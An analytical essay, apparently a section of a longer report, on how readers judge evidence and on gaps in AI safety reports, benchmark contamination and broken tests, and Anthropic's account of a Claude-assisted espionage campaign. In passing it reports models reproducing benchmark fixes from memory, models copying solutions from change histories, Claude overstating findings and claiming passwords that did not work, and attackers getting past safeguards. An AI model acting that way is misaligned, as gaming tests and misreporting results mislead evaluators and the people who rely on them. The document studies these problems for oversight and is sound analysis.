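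Admitting an error can make a person seem less competent but more honest. Altenmüller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which readers thought a science blogger less expert, but more honest and well-meaning, after the blogger corrected a mistake. The blogger had overgeneralised a result, which may have looked careless. In the first experiment, the psychologist with doubts attributed them to methods he had learned since, and readers thought him no less expert. The plan for a *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites a 2024 study in which an invented virologist and an invented climate scientist seemed more trustworthy when they admitted the limits of their knowledge.

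How much a statement of uncertainty lowers readers' trust depends on its wording. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, in which readers saw official figures with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range lowered trust in the figure and its source only slightly. A verbal statement that the true figure could be higher or lower reduced trust more. This gives some support to Lifland's worry that a prominent disclaimer about intuitive judgement would make outsiders dismiss the AI 2027 forecast. The range of dates already in the forecast probably reduced trust less than such a disclaimer would.

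Candour should sometimes make people less willing to act, so uptake alone is a poor measure of its success. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues described a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine to thousands of people in the United States and Denmark. Frank descriptions of the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered their trust.

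Hyde (2025) argues in *there is a cost to being honest about science* that some forms of openness can make people trust science less. This is plausible when the disclosure is bad news, as with Petersen's vaccine example or a failed replication. The loss of trust is a reason for secrecy only if that trust was justified. People who become less willing to accept a vaccine after reading accurate information about its drawbacks may have corrected a mistake.

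### Equations, neuroscience and graphs

Technical material can also raise trust when it adds nothing to the argument. In 2012 Kimmo Eriksson showed people with postgraduate degrees two published abstracts and asked them to judge the quality of the research. He had added a sentence to one abstract that made no sense there and contained an equation from an unrelated paper. Readers with degrees in the humanities, social sciences and some other fields rated the research with the equation more highly, but those trained in mathematics, science or technology did not.

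In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues ran a similar test with explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were sound, and others only restated the finding. Half of each kind included a remark about brain areas that was irrelevant to the logic. Untrained adults, students on a neuroscience course, and experts all preferred the sound explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience made the untrained adults and students more satisfied, particularly with the bad explanations. It did not make the experts more satisfied, and they rated the sound explanations slightly lower when it was included.

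This experiment comes close to testing whether technical filler works as well as a real method. Untrained readers could still tell a sound explanation from a bad one, but the filler made the difference harder for them to see. A single course did not protect the students from this effect, so a little technical education may not be enough.

Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported in 2014 that more people believed a claim about a new drug when it came with a simple graph, even though the graph only repeated the text. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen could not reproduce the effect in four experiments published in 2018. That same year, Wansink resigned from Cornell University after an investigation found that he had misreported research data. This does not prove that the graph study was wrong, but the failed replications are a much stronger reason to doubt that a simple graph persuades people by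 itself.

The effect of irrelevant detail may therefore depend on whether readers can tell that it is irrelevant. Most adults can see that a simple bar chart adds nothing to the sentence above it, but few people outside mathematics can tell at a glance that an equation is nonsense in its context, so readers may assume it is meaningful. This explanation fits the studies, but they differ in their readers, topics and measures, and Eriksson's result rests on a single added sentence.

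Badges could cause the same problem as filler if readers take them as proof of quality. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* argues that preregistration badges will create false confidence because journals routinely award them to papers with undisclosed departures from their plans. It quotes a colleague's remark that "you can trust the findings because the study was pre-registered". The remark is anecdotal, and the lay readers in Wiechert's experiment gave the label no credit. Over-trust is probably a greater risk among people who already admire preregistration.

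### Who can use the detail

Readers seem to respond to a methodological detail when they notice it and know what it implies. Almost everyone understands that a larger sample means more evidence. A replication matters only to readers who know how often single studies fail, which may be why it influenced people with doctorates and not the others. Among the communication scholars in Song's third experiment, openness strongly affected only early-career researchers, perhaps because they trained after the reforms began. Older scholars may rely more on their own reading of the study.

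Lack of knowledge may not be the only obstacle, because explaining open science has had mixed results. Song's experiments and ZBW's reading of Rosman's results suggest that explanation helps. But in a study presented at the SIPS conference (2025), a meeting on reforming psychology, 276 people in Austria received a short introduction to open science before reading summaries of psychological findings, and openness did not raise their trust. A sample of that size could have missed a small effect. The glossary in Wiechert's experiment did not help preregistration either. An explanation may have to appear right next to the study, as in two of Song's experiments, but readers are then also more likely to guess what the experimenter wants.

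Jamieson and colleagues suggest that a good sign of trustworthiness should be clear, hard to miss, hard for a cheat to copy, and given by someone without a stake in the result. They also suggest giving researchers detailed signs and everyone else simpler ones. Eriksson's equation was too easy to copy, and Field's one-sentence note about a posted plan was too easy to miss. A report that listed its missing settings in plain words, as Reuel and colleagues' records for officials do, would make a gap visible in the same way as an empty badge.

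### How far the results apply to AI claims

None of these experiments used a claim about AI, and most used short, invented summaries of psychology. Some of the findings should still apply to AI, because they concern what readers can understand, not the subject itself. Readers who can't interpret "preregistered" probably won't understand "retained reasoning" or "compaction" either. Readers without the relevant training may also be too impressed by a formula for a logistic curve, whether or not it suits the data.

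Large numbers probably sway readers of AI claims too, and can mislead them. METR's enlarged suite has 228 tasks, but a leading model's time horizon depends mostly on the few dozen longest. A forecaster can run a simulation 100,000 times overnight, and readers may treat that number as a sample size. Extra runs smooth the curve but add no evidence about the future, because every run draws on the same guesses. titotal's complaint that AI 2027 looked more rigorous than it was was partly about graphs like these.

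Other findings are harder to apply to AI forecasts. Few people have firm views about false memories or caffeine, so a small cue can sway them. Many readers of AI forecasts already think that the danger is real or that the companies are exaggerating it, and they may judge a method by whether they like its conclusion. Politics also shaped how Americans reacted to the Climategate emails. The average effect in a vignette experiment can therefore hide opposite reactions in groups that disagree about AI.

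The experiments on openness also did not test what happens when critics use it. Participants saw a badge or a description and rated their trust. Readers of METR's paper or the AI 2027 supplement could go on to read criticism by Witkin or titotal, and their trust in the authors then depended on the criticism and the reply. A gain of half a point for openness could easily be smaller than the loss from one well-publicised bug. An experiment on that question would need at least three groups. One would read a forecast without its method, another would read it with the method, and the rest would also read an accurate criticism that the method had made possible. The experimenter could then compare the loss of trust from a discovered error with the gain from openness, and vary the publisher's reply.

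Many capability claims come from companies testing their own products, and people tend to distrust privately funded research. Song's and Rosman's teams both used vignettes to test whether openness could make up for this distrust, and neither found evidence that it did. A company that publishes its code may gain some trust, as a university might, but readers would still trust it less because of its funding.

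## What AI developers' safety reports leave out, and what critics make of it

Much of the public evidence about dangerous AI capabilities comes from companies testing their own models. When a company doesn't publish its method, critics have no formula to work backwards from and no data to re-analyse. They can still list what is missing, and they can easily present a gap in a safety report as a sign that the company is hiding something or doesn't know how dangerous its model is.

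### One verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In its 2025 model report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind concluded that the model was not dangerously good at helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reasoned that the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The company gave results from six multiple-choice tests and mentioned red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from a model.

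A reader would need six things to judge this verdict:

- The threat model, which is who might misuse the AI and for what. A step that stops a biology student may not stop someone with a doctorate.
- Sample questions, because it is easier to recall a fact than to work out why an experiment failed.
- The elicitation, since a low score may only mean that the testers wrote poor prompts or gave the model no tools.
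- A human baseline. A score of 60% means little unless readers know whether experts get 40% or 90%.
- The score that the company would have considered dangerous.
- The reasoning that leads from the test scores and the red-teaming to the verdict.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added human experts' scores from published research to the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

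One of these comparisons, on a virology test, favors the model because the experts had to find every correct answer to a question, while the model had to pick only one. If a question has five options, a random guess at a single answer is right 20% of the time, but a random guess at the full set is right only about 3% of the time, because there are 31 possible sets.

The verdict could be right despite the experts' scores, because a model can answer written questions as well as a virologist and still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. The company may have relied on that difference or on its red-teaming, but it did not say which, so critics could reasonably ask why a model that matched experts was not dangerous.

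### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of complaint into a checklist of 28 items in six groups. It covers benchmarks, or fixed sets of test questions or tasks, on chemical and biological capabilities. Researchers from GovAI, SecureBio and METR helped write it, with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

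| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 items) | The capability and threat the test is about; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it. If people graded the answers: who they were, how they graded, how often they agreed. If a model did: which model, how it graded, whether anyone compared it with other graders |
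| Elicitation (3) | The model version; which safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them; the prompts, tools and other methods that testers used |
| Model performance (3) | Average or best scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline (5) | With a human baseline: who took part and how the testers found them; their scores, and how their test differed from the model's; how the testers drew out their best performance. Without one: why not, and what other comparison readers can use |
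| Interpretation (5) | The verdict and its evidence; what results would have changed it, and whether the developer recorded this in advance; predictions about performance in the near future; how long staff had to interpret the results before release; notable disagreements |

A developer gets one point for fully meeting an item and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. The item on the number of questions, for example, requires the developer to report how many the model answered. If the developer used only part of a longer test, it must also report the test's full length and explain how it chose the questions.

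The item on dangerous scores matters most for a safety verdict. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, a developer records before the test that a score below 60%, the level of novices with a science degree, would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence of that skill, because the questions are easier than real laboratory work. Suppose a reader gives a model a 20% chance of having the skill, and expects every model with the skill and half of those without it to score at least 60%. A score below 60% would then rule out the skill, but a score of 60% or more would raise her estimate only to 33%.

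The items on elicitation are there because a model with its safeguards on may refuse dangerous questions and so look less capable than it would be for someone who got round the safeguards. Testing only a version without safeguards can also understate what a model can do. On two of OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also makes a model slightly worse.

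STREAM counts information only if it is in the model report itself, so a developer that uses a public benchmark loses points for leaving out human scores that anyone can find in the benchmark's paper. It also grades the reporting rather than the test. A developer could get full marks for completely describing a badly designed test, so a high score is not evidence that a model is safe. Developers may leave out hazardous details without losing points if an independent party has seen them and vouches for them.

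### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed's team applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored each item separately, then all three authors settled the disagreements. They counted 23 items instead of 28, which is consistent with no test needing both sets of grading items or both sets of baseline items.

Sixteen of the 23 items were met, in part or in full, by at least one report for at least one test, and eight were met in full. No single test came close to 16. Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 applicable items for any one test, and Anthropic at most 11 of 23. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test of laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for another test in the same report.

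The companies left out different things. All three used a version of the same virology test, but Google DeepMind's report was the only one with labelled confidence intervals and the only one without the human scores. Each company could have improved its report by adding information that a rival had included, often in a sentence or two.

None of the three met the remaining seven items, which include a sample question, a full description of the elicitation, and the results that would have led the company to a different verdict. Anthropic's report describes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps of making them. Without a sample question, readers can't tell whether correct answers required facts found in a library or a plan that would work. With only 33 questions, a score near 50% is also uncertain by about 17 points either way, even if the questions are good.

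Changes to a test can also mislead readers who know the original. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which looks like no progress. OpenAI had used the easier format, with one correct answer per question. When the test's makers at SecureBio later ran both models on the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The makers had not yet published their recommended format when OpenAI wrote its report, but readers still got the wrong impression. OpenAI did clearly explain its changes to the laboratory protocol test.

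Developers may have good reasons for some of these gaps. Publishing test questions carries the usual risks, and describing the elicitation could help competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single question with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI did in earlier research. This would show readers what a test is like, and the downside seems small.

The comparison has limits. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. All three scorers had helped write the standard, although they sent each company its assessment before publication and considered its objections. They chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so the average report was probably worse. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so the scoring needs repeating on newer models. According to the Stanford researchers, even GPT-6 Astra's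 system card left out the number of questions in its hallucination test, one of the simplest items on the STREAM list.

### Whether the results support the verdicts

Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work for the website AI Lab Watch, criticized the same generation of reports more harshly. He argued that they mostly do not support the companies' claims that their models are safe. He said the companies publish results that often look strong, then conclude that the model is not too dangerous, usually without explaining how the results support that conclusion.

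Stein-Perlman's discussion of o3 is a good example. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have put them in its high-risk category. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was close to its ceiling, and it matched or substantially beat the expert baseline on the other three. Stein-Perlman thought these results seemed to suggest that o3 had dangerous capabilities, and certainly didn't rule them out. OpenAI did not explain why it thought otherwise, or what result would have changed its mind.

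OpenAI could have made the plausible argument that written tests exaggerate what a novice could do with the model's help. But if that was its reason, no score on these four tests could have shown danger, and the tests did little to support the verdict. Reed and colleagues are more sympathetic to companies that weigh the evidence as a whole instead of fixing a strict threshold, because nobody yet knows how much weight each test deserves. They still want companies to publish in advance an example of results that would signal a much higher risk. OpenAI already had such "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests without explaining how they combined into a verdict.

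Sometimes a company published no number. Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on one set of simulated computer networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already succeeded on two of the three networks, so Stein-Perlman inferred that Opus 4's performance must be high. He also found the company's reasons for ruling out danger very unclear.

He also thought the companies underestimated their models through poor elicitation. Outsiders can rarely check this, so he used the few cases where somebody had repeated a test:

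- On a subset of RE-Bench, the machine-learning research problems, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model.
- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after it allowed the model several attempts.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%.

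Allowing more attempts can raise a model's chance of success without a better model or better prompts. If a model succeeds on 15% of independent attempts, it will succeed at least once in eight attempts about 73% of the time. The 73% matters more to a researcher who can easily recognise a good answer, while the 15% may matter more to one who can't. If a developer reports only one of these numbers and doesn't state how many attempts it allowed, readers can't tell whether the number is the success rate for one attempt or for several.

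Stein-Perlman said he had cherry-picked his examples because too little information was public for a systematic analysis, so they show that large errors happen but not how often. He also accepted that Meta's model did not have dangerous cybersecurity capabilities, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its test could not have supported it. One reader of his critique noted that outsiders can test released models, which limits how much a company can hide. But outsiders usually get the version with safeguards, so they can't easily check what the model could do without those safeguards.

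Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an outside analyst who had the same trouble with an earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview. The analyst could not tell from the published tests whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

Companies that release a model without a safety report avoid such detailed criticism but are criticized for the omission. According to Transformer, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. In the meantime, outsiders did not know whether Google had tested its model for dangerous capabilities. A checklist like STREAM gives a missing report no score, so a company that publishes nothing can look better than one that publishes a flawed report.

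### Who ran the test, and what the law requires

STREAM barely covers who ran a test and whether they were free to report what they found. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators also report their expertise and background, how much access and time they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. METR did some of this when it disclosed that OpenAI's staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

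Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine such topics, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and much lower on access and resources (0.35) and on how the evaluators had been chosen and paid (0.15). Scores varied widely even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging from 0.56 to 1.44. As with STREAM, these scores measure only disclosure, so an evaluator who admits that nobody reviewed the work, and explains why, gets full marks for review.

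The EvalCards format, by Dhar and colleagues, resembles a one-page summary of all of a model's results. It lists each test with its score, metric and prompting method, along with any outside risk assessment. The team tested the format by filling in cards for three models. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, had reported safety as a single average of 80.6 across six sets of questions. The model could have scored about 80 on each set, or 90 on five and 34 on the sixth. For Gemini Flash 2.0, a Google blog post mentioned a review by an internal safety committee but gave no findings. The team found no specific safety results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model.

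Dhar and colleagues also want developers to publish a procedure for disputing a result, with a named team and reply deadlines. This would have helped Stein-Perlman and Reed, who had no formal way to make a company answer. Nobody has yet tested whether readers understand the cards better than ordinary model reports.

For most of this period, disclosure was voluntary. Google and OpenAI had promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports for all significant new public models, though some people argued that this did not require a report on the day of release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators by the time they release a new frontier model. They can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive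 details but must explain what kind of information they removed and why. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them against attacks. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice give the EU's AI Office a detailed report, but publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

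These rules make it harder for a company to publish nothing, but they do little about the gaps that critics found in 2025. A company could summarise its assessments and results for California without including a sample question, a human baseline or the score that would have changed its conclusion. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks in 2025, and most had no guidance on how to report an evaluation rigorously.

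### An espionage campaign without technical evidence

Companies also make claims about past misuse of their models, and no checklist like STREAM covers these. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, described an operation the company had detected in mid-September. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a handful. Anthropic wrote that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

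Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with such reports. These are traces of an attack, such as web domains or the digital fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can search for on their own networks. Anthropic published none, and it did not name the group's hacking tools or targets or give its reasons for blaming China.

| Claim | What Anthropic published | What would have let outsiders check it |
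|---|---|---|
| A group attacked about 30 organisations | Types of target | Indicators, or confirmation from victims |
| The group worked for the Chinese state | A statement of "high confidence" | Links to earlier Chinese operations |
| Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work | Rates of requests; two sample timelines | Logs, prompts, and a count of human interventions |

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's AI cyberattack paper contained nothing defenders could act on and described techniques that existing tools already detect. A specialist known as djnn argued that hardly any of it could be verified, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The Stack also noted that the security firm Volexity had published indicators of compromise a month earlier in a report on suspected Chinese hackers who used AI. That makes it harder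 to argue that such reports can't include them.

Some critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released open models, so he had an interest too. China's foreign ministry also used the lack of published evidence against the company. As The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) reports, a spokesperson said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence".

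Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered some of this in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. He also gave reasons for blaming China that the report had left out. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese operations, its targets suited China's Ministry of State Security, and its members worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He added that he could not reveal everything.

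Klein's answer is a reasonable explanation for withholding the indicators, since publishing them would also tell the attackers what to change. It doesn't explain why the report left out the attackers' working hours, which he was willing to give a journalist. His reasons for attributing the attack to Chinese state hackers are also circumstantial. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own, although she thought they might have wanted to be seen.

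Indicators would not have settled the claim that attracted the most attention, that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic didn't define that figure. In its two sample timelines, Claude works for one to four hours while a human spends 2 to 10 minutes, and for two to six hours while a human spends 5 to 20 minutes. Measured by time, Claude did about 95% of the work in those examples. But Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people had done beforehand. Counting that work would lower the AI's share, perhaps by a lot.

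Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks and asked how often humans had intervened, where the model had made things up, and which tasks ordinary tools could have done just as well. Anthropic had already disclosed that Claude often overstated its findings, sometimes claiming to have passwords that didn't work, and that this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That admission makes the account more believable, but it did not satisfy people who wanted evidence for the main claim. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, still doubted that attackers could get a model to do things it refuses to do for everyone else (TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*).

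A more patient view in SC Media was that the technical description was useful for planning defences but the specific claims needed independent verification, which often takes time because victims and governments must finish their own investigations first.

Anthropic has since published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) calls it the company's most detailed account of Claude's misuse. In a separate analysis of hackers' methods, Anthropic explained that its findings came from 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its own investigators identified them. Readers can see from this description that the sample leaves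 out anyone Anthropic failed to catch, a group that probably includes a disproportionate share of the most skilful attackers.

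## Checking claims when the method cannot be fully published

Anthropic shared its traces of the espionage campaign with trusted organisations but not the public. Evaluators of AI models often face the same choice, either because publishing a detail would help people cause harm or because models would train on published test questions.

### What each reason covers

To test whether a model can help make a weapon, evaluators need questions about making weapons and a list of correct answers, which together come close to an instruction manual. Records of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) are risky to publish for the same reason. ISED suggests publishing a general description of the setup instead of the records. It also suggests explaining how the evaluators wrote and checked the questions, possibly with invented examples, instead of publishing the questions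 themselves.

A redacted example can still be informative. McCaslin and colleagues invented one that asks for a laboratory protocol to enhance a pathogen, with the pathogen and the trait blacked out. Most of the sample answer is also redacted, with labels showing that the gaps stand for about 600 words of procedure and 450 words of containment measures. The question is listed at the 54th percentile for difficulty. The example shows readers that the test demands long, multi-step answers while giving a would-be attacker almost no information.

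The second problem, contamination, can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train models on much of the public internet. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones. Keeping questions off the internet only partly prevents this, because an evaluator testing a commercial model usually has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the company could log it. Developers can also train on imitations of published questions, so ISED thinks evaluators must hold back a large share of a test to reduce the risk substantially.

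Neither reason justifies hiding the number of questions, the score that would have worried the developer, or who paid for the test.

### A public test that models had seen

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the code from before the repair, and writes a fix. Automated tests that the model can't see check whether the fix works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

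Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. Some tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. One, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for work that the problem description left out. One problem came from a change that repaired three bugs, but its description mentioned only one.

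The 59.4% applies only to the problems o3 struggled with, so it overstates the fault rate of the whole test. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If those were impossible and the rest were fair, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best model had reached 80.9%. The real number of faulty problems is probably higher than 82, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed and so was unlikely to find tests that accept bad solutions.

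OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the problem description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced parts of some original fixes from memory. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its ID. OpenAI did not estimate how many points this exposure added to any model's score.

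Because the test problems are public, readers can look up OpenAI's examples and judge them. That is useful because OpenAI built the test it audited and sells models that compete on it.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A software filter flagged 286 of these tasks for review. Engineers judged 249 tasks broken (34.1% of the public tasks), while AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4%).

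The engineers' figures make the top score look suspicious. Their main complaint about roughly 69 of the broken tasks was that the tests were too lenient. They thought the other 180 or so could fail correct solutions, and a model that failed all of those could score at most 75%. The best model scored high enough that it must have passed at least 35 of them. It may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or it may have found the answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after catching some models copying solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

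### A private test with errors in its answers

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, keeps nearly all of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark private. They are original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and Epoch's software checks the answer.

Epoch AI underestimated the errors in its own FrontierMath test for a long time. When it published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The 12 June revision, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of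 the original 350.

An error in the answer key usually makes a model look worse, because the software rejects its correct answer. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the corrected version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. When a test serves as an early warning of powerful AI, understating ability is more dangerous than overstating it.

Faults survived in both tests for about a year and a half after their first release, so openness alone didn't lead to quick discovery, but it did let outsiders check the faults afterwards. Anyone can confirm that a SWE-bench test imports a function nobody mentioned, while readers have to take Epoch's word for which FrontierMath answers were wrong. Epoch deserves credit for publishing a large and embarrassing number that few outsiders could have discovered.

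### Who had paid for FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming its main funder. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark, compared with a previous best of 2%. An updated version of Epoch's paper, published the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support.

In January 2025 a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, revealed that many of the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark's problems hadn't known about the funding. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that more than 60 mathematicians had contributed and that most believed only Epoch would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the post that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding until around o3's launch. He called this a mistake. He also wrote that OpenAI had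 most of the problems and solutions, under a "verbal agreement" not to train models on them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* described the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see every problem and every solution, except the solutions to a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. Epoch also conceded that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but that it had told only some of them.

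Critics on LessWrong thought that a promise not to train on the problems did not address the main danger. A company can run dozens of experimental models on a test and keep whichever changes raise the score, without training on any of the questions. Unlike its rivals, OpenAI could do this with FrontierMath. Some contributors may also have believed they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI, and would not have helped a company improve its models.

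Meyer (2025) covered the severe reaction for Fortune in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. The economist Paul Romer wrote of FrontierMath's "collapse" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. That was premature, since developers were still competing on the test in 2026. Nobody in the dispute produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the 25% score was genuine, but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test on unseen problems.

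The 50 reserved problems would have been a weak check for inflated scores. If a model's true score is 25%, its result on 50 problems could easily be 12 points higher or lower, so the check would have revealed only large inflation.

The two good reasons for secrecy, to avoid leaking questions and to avoid helping anyone build a weapon, did not apply to OpenAI's funding of Epoch. One LessWrong commenter didn't mind that Epoch took the money or that OpenAI had the solutions, but objected that Epoch had concealed this.

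### Public design, private content

Truong and colleagues propose a compromise between open and closed tests, in which a test's design is public and its content is private. The design is the ability that the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The content is the questions, the answers, the rule for deciding whether an answer is right, and the way individual marks add up to a score.

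Their argument for private content comes partly from economic models of incentives. If a company doesn't know exactly what a test will reward, it has to spread its effort over everything the test might cover. Their main precedent is the SAT, the American university admission test, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They also insist that test-makers keep replacing the questions, since hidden questions leak with use.

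SWE-bench Verified supports the proposal's case for withholding test content, because publishing the content let models learn it. But the faulty tests were also part of the content, and the published design gave no hint of them. It would have reassured readers that three engineers had reviewed every problem, which was true.

FrontierMath came close to following the proposal. Epoch kept most problems private but published a description of the test, its prompt, its code and some sample problems, and the answers were still often wrong. So a public design is not enough without an outsider's estimate of the error rate. That estimate could require checking only a few problems. If 42% of the problems are faulty and a mathematician bound to secrecy checks ten at random, the chance that all ten are sound is about 0.4%. Even if she recognised only half of the errors, the chance that she found none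 would be about 9%.

The proposal is also unclear about scoring. Truong and colleagues count the scoring rule as content, which should be secret, but elsewhere they want scoring criteria to be public. They worry that companies will exploit a known rule, citing Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on the better of two anonymous answers. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of a model there and published only the strongest. But Meta's advantage came from choosing among private results, which a secret rule would not prevent. Publishing the scoring rules seems better on balance, since without them readers can't tell whether a score counts the first attempt or the best of eight.

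Nor does their definition of design include who owns the questions and who has seen them. FrontierMath's critics needed exactly those facts.

### A statement from someone who has seen the rest

STREAM lets a developer withhold a hazardous detail if an independent party, such as a government AI institute, vouches for it in the model report. The statement shows that the detail exists and that somebody outside the company has looked at it. How much more it shows depends on what the independent party did. Using the company's prompts to reproduce the score provides much stronger evidence than confirming that the company handed them over.

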